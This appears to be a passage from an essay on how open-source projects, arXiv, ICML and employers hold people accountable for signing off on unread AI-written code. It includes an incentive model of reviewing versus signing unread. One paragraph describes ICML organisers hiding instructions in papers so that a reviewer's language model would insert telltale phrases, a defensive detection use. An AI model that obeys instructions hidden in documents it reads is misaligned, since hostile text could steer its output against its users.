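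Bans are little use against the person who runs the project. In 2025, contributors to GZDoom, software for playing and modifying the game Doom, discovered that its lead developer, Christoph Oelckers, had used AI-generated patches without disclosing it. He told critics to feel free to "fork the project", meaning copy the code and develop it separately. Tom's Hardware reports that the overwhelming majority of contributors did so and formed UZDoom. Oelckers had submitted the patches and also had the most authority over the code, so his colleagues could penalise him only by leaving. They objected to the lack of disclosure, but the dispute doesn't show that he had failed to check the patches.

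Academic publishing has clearer penalties. Researchers use the website arXiv to post papers before peer review. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain unmistakable evidence of unchecked AI output. An invented reference or a chatbot's leftover remarks to its user would be enough. After the ban, these authors must get each paper accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before they can post it. Every author takes responsibility for the whole paper, so someone who trusted a careless co-author can lose access too. The site's moderators do not carry out peer review, so their decision to post a paper does not mean they have checked its references.

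Some reviewers for the 2026 meeting of ICML, a machine-learning conference, agreed not to use language models. To check, the organisers hid instructions in the papers that would lead a model to include particular phrases in its review. In March, they rejected nearly 500 papers by people whose own reviews showed they had used a model, which also penalised their co-authors. Breaking a promise about using AI is different from falsely certifying a check, but the case shows that an organisation can catch false statements on a large scale when it designs a test for them. Maintainers could not easily use the same test, because most projects allow AI and need to know whether a person read its output.

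### What kernel maintainers said about enforcement

*On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes how kernel developers discussed enforcement in August 2025, before they had a written rule. Kees Cook argued that a ban on AI-written patches would be "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". Mark Brown expected some people to use AI tools without disclosing it, whatever the policy, and wanted to encourage honesty so that reviewers could take AI use into account.

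Torvalds later argued similarly that careless contributors won't read the documentation anyway. This is a good argument against relying on a written duty to review. It also means accountability has to come from what maintainers do after a patch arrives.

Al Viro came closest to proposing a practical test when he said that someone must be "able to handle active questioning" about a patch, whoever or whatever wrote it. David Hildenbrand worried that contributors who didn't understand their code would pass his questions to the tool that wrote it. A maintainer who suspects this could ask about the contributor's own tests or discuss the patch live, but both take more time than reading an emailed answer.

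Submitters also can't properly vouch for the copyright status of AI-written code. In the same debate, Michal Hocko asked how maintainers could know whether such code contained someone else's copyrighted work. Levin answered that this was what the submitter's sign-off was for. Corbet pointed out that the submitter is unlikely to be better able to judge than the maintainer. A submitter can read code and test whether it works, but usually can't search all of the model's training data. The charge that sign-offs shift blame is therefore much stronger for copyright than for ordinary bugs.

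Some developers still want a firmer policy. One who posts as ljs wrote that the AI abuse he had feared was now happening, and that the kernel's documents should have said clearly that maintainers would reject such patches outright. Refusing a patch is the only penalty maintainers can always impose. It protects the code, but the submitter loses little if an agent wrote the patch in a few minutes.

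### When signing unread pays

A calculation with illustrative figures shows why the chance of exposure matters so much. Suppose reading a change takes 60 minutes, and one AI-written change in five is defective. Maintainers trace a defect to the signer one time in four, and the penalty is as bad as losing 600 minutes. To favour reading as much as possible, assume it would find every defect.

The expected loss from signing without reading is:

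0.2 × 0.25 × 600 = 30 minutes

Reading the code takes twice as much time as it saves, so a purely self-interested person signs without reading. If the project doubled either the chance of tracing a defect or the penalty, that would only make the two options equal. If reading finds only half of the defects, it saves 15 minutes.

Now suppose that maintainers question submitters, and that this exposes unread work three times in ten. The penalty applies whether or not the change is defective, so the expected loss from questioning alone is:

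0.3 × 600 = 180 minutes

Reading the code is now easily worth a submitter's time. If maintainers' questions catch nine in ten submitters who haven't read the code, they need to question only one submitter in three. At ten minutes each, they spend an average of just over three minutes per change.

Another advantage of questioning is that the expected loss it imposes does not shrink as agents improve. If only one change in fifty were defective, the expected loss from tracing defects would fall from 30 minutes to three, but the loss from questioning would still be 180 minutes. A project that wants people to understand good code as well as bad therefore has a reason to penalise unread work directly.

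| Situation | Chance of a penalty | Penalty (minutes) | Expected loss from signing unread | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers trace defects | 5% | 600 | 30 | 60 |
| Maintainers question submitters | 30% | 600 | 180 | 60 |
| Questioning, with a disposable account | 30% | 30 | 9 | 60 |
| Questioning, with a manager's deadline | 30% | 600 | 180 | 210 |

Like the earlier model of checking, this calculation leaves out conscience. It also assumes that careful submitters always answer the questions well. If one in twenty gave a poor answer and received the full penalty, careful submitters would also lose ten minutes on average. That wouldn't change the result, but it would be unfair to nervous newcomers and people working in a second language, so a project should let them try again.

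### Disposable identities

A penalty can't be much worse than the effort of escaping it. If a banned contributor can start again with a new account in 30 minutes, the expected loss from questioning is only nine minutes, and signing without reading is again the better choice. With the same chance of exposure, an identity would have to be worth more than 200 minutes to its owner for reading to be the better choice.

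Projects can make identities more valuable. *To Ban or not to Ban?* describes Vouch, a system that may require newcomers to get an existing participant's endorsement before contributing. The tracing tool Jaeger limits how many pull requests new contributors can have open. A newcomer who has earned an endorsement or a higher limit has something to lose. But these measures also make it harder for honest newcomers to start, and an endorser may know no more about a newcomer's code than the maintainers do.

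LWN's *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets* reports that most AI-assisted kernel patches come from people the community didn't previously know, and that two large patch sets from respected developers were received rather differently. Trusting these developers more is reasonable, because they are easier to find and already have reputations to lose if they are careless. But Rostedt trusted Levin for similar reasons and missed a mistake.

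### When managers set the workload

Employees can't easily abandon the names they sign with, but they may not control how much time they have to read. Suppose a senior engineer must approve 12 agent-written changes in an eight-hour day. Reading them at 60 minutes each would take 12 hours, so no penalty could get the engineer to read them all that day. If a manager also punishes delays, and the engineer loses the equivalent of another 150 minutes for each late change, the total loss from reading a change and finishing it late is 210 minutes, which exceeds the expected loss of 180 minutes from signing it unread.

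Raising the penalty above 700 minutes would make reading worthwhile again, but the engineer would then miss the manager's target. The engineer loses either way, while the manager who set the target loses nothing unless someone traces the problem back to the workload. In this situation, the criticism that an attestation only shifts blame is justified.

Green has pointed to the same pressure on people who review automated decisions. A University of Michigan news item, *Green* (Hindi, 2025), quotes him as saying that they are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Amazon's reported sign-off rule came after the company had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025, according to PC Gamer. The layoffs covered many kinds of work, so we can't tell from this figure how many changes each senior engineer had to approve.

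Pressure to use AI can add to the burden on engineers. *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026) discusses the memo behind Amazon's October guideline, which invites engineers to report where AI doesn't help but also recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption. An engineer who uses agents sparingly so they can read all the code the agents write might worry about being in that group.

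A company can make a signature fairer by limiting how many changes each person has to approve and letting them refuse the rest without a penalty. In the example, an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on review can read four changes. If the manager wants all 12 approved, either the company needs two more reviewers with the same amount of time, or someone with the authority to accept the risk has to sign for the eight that nobody will read.
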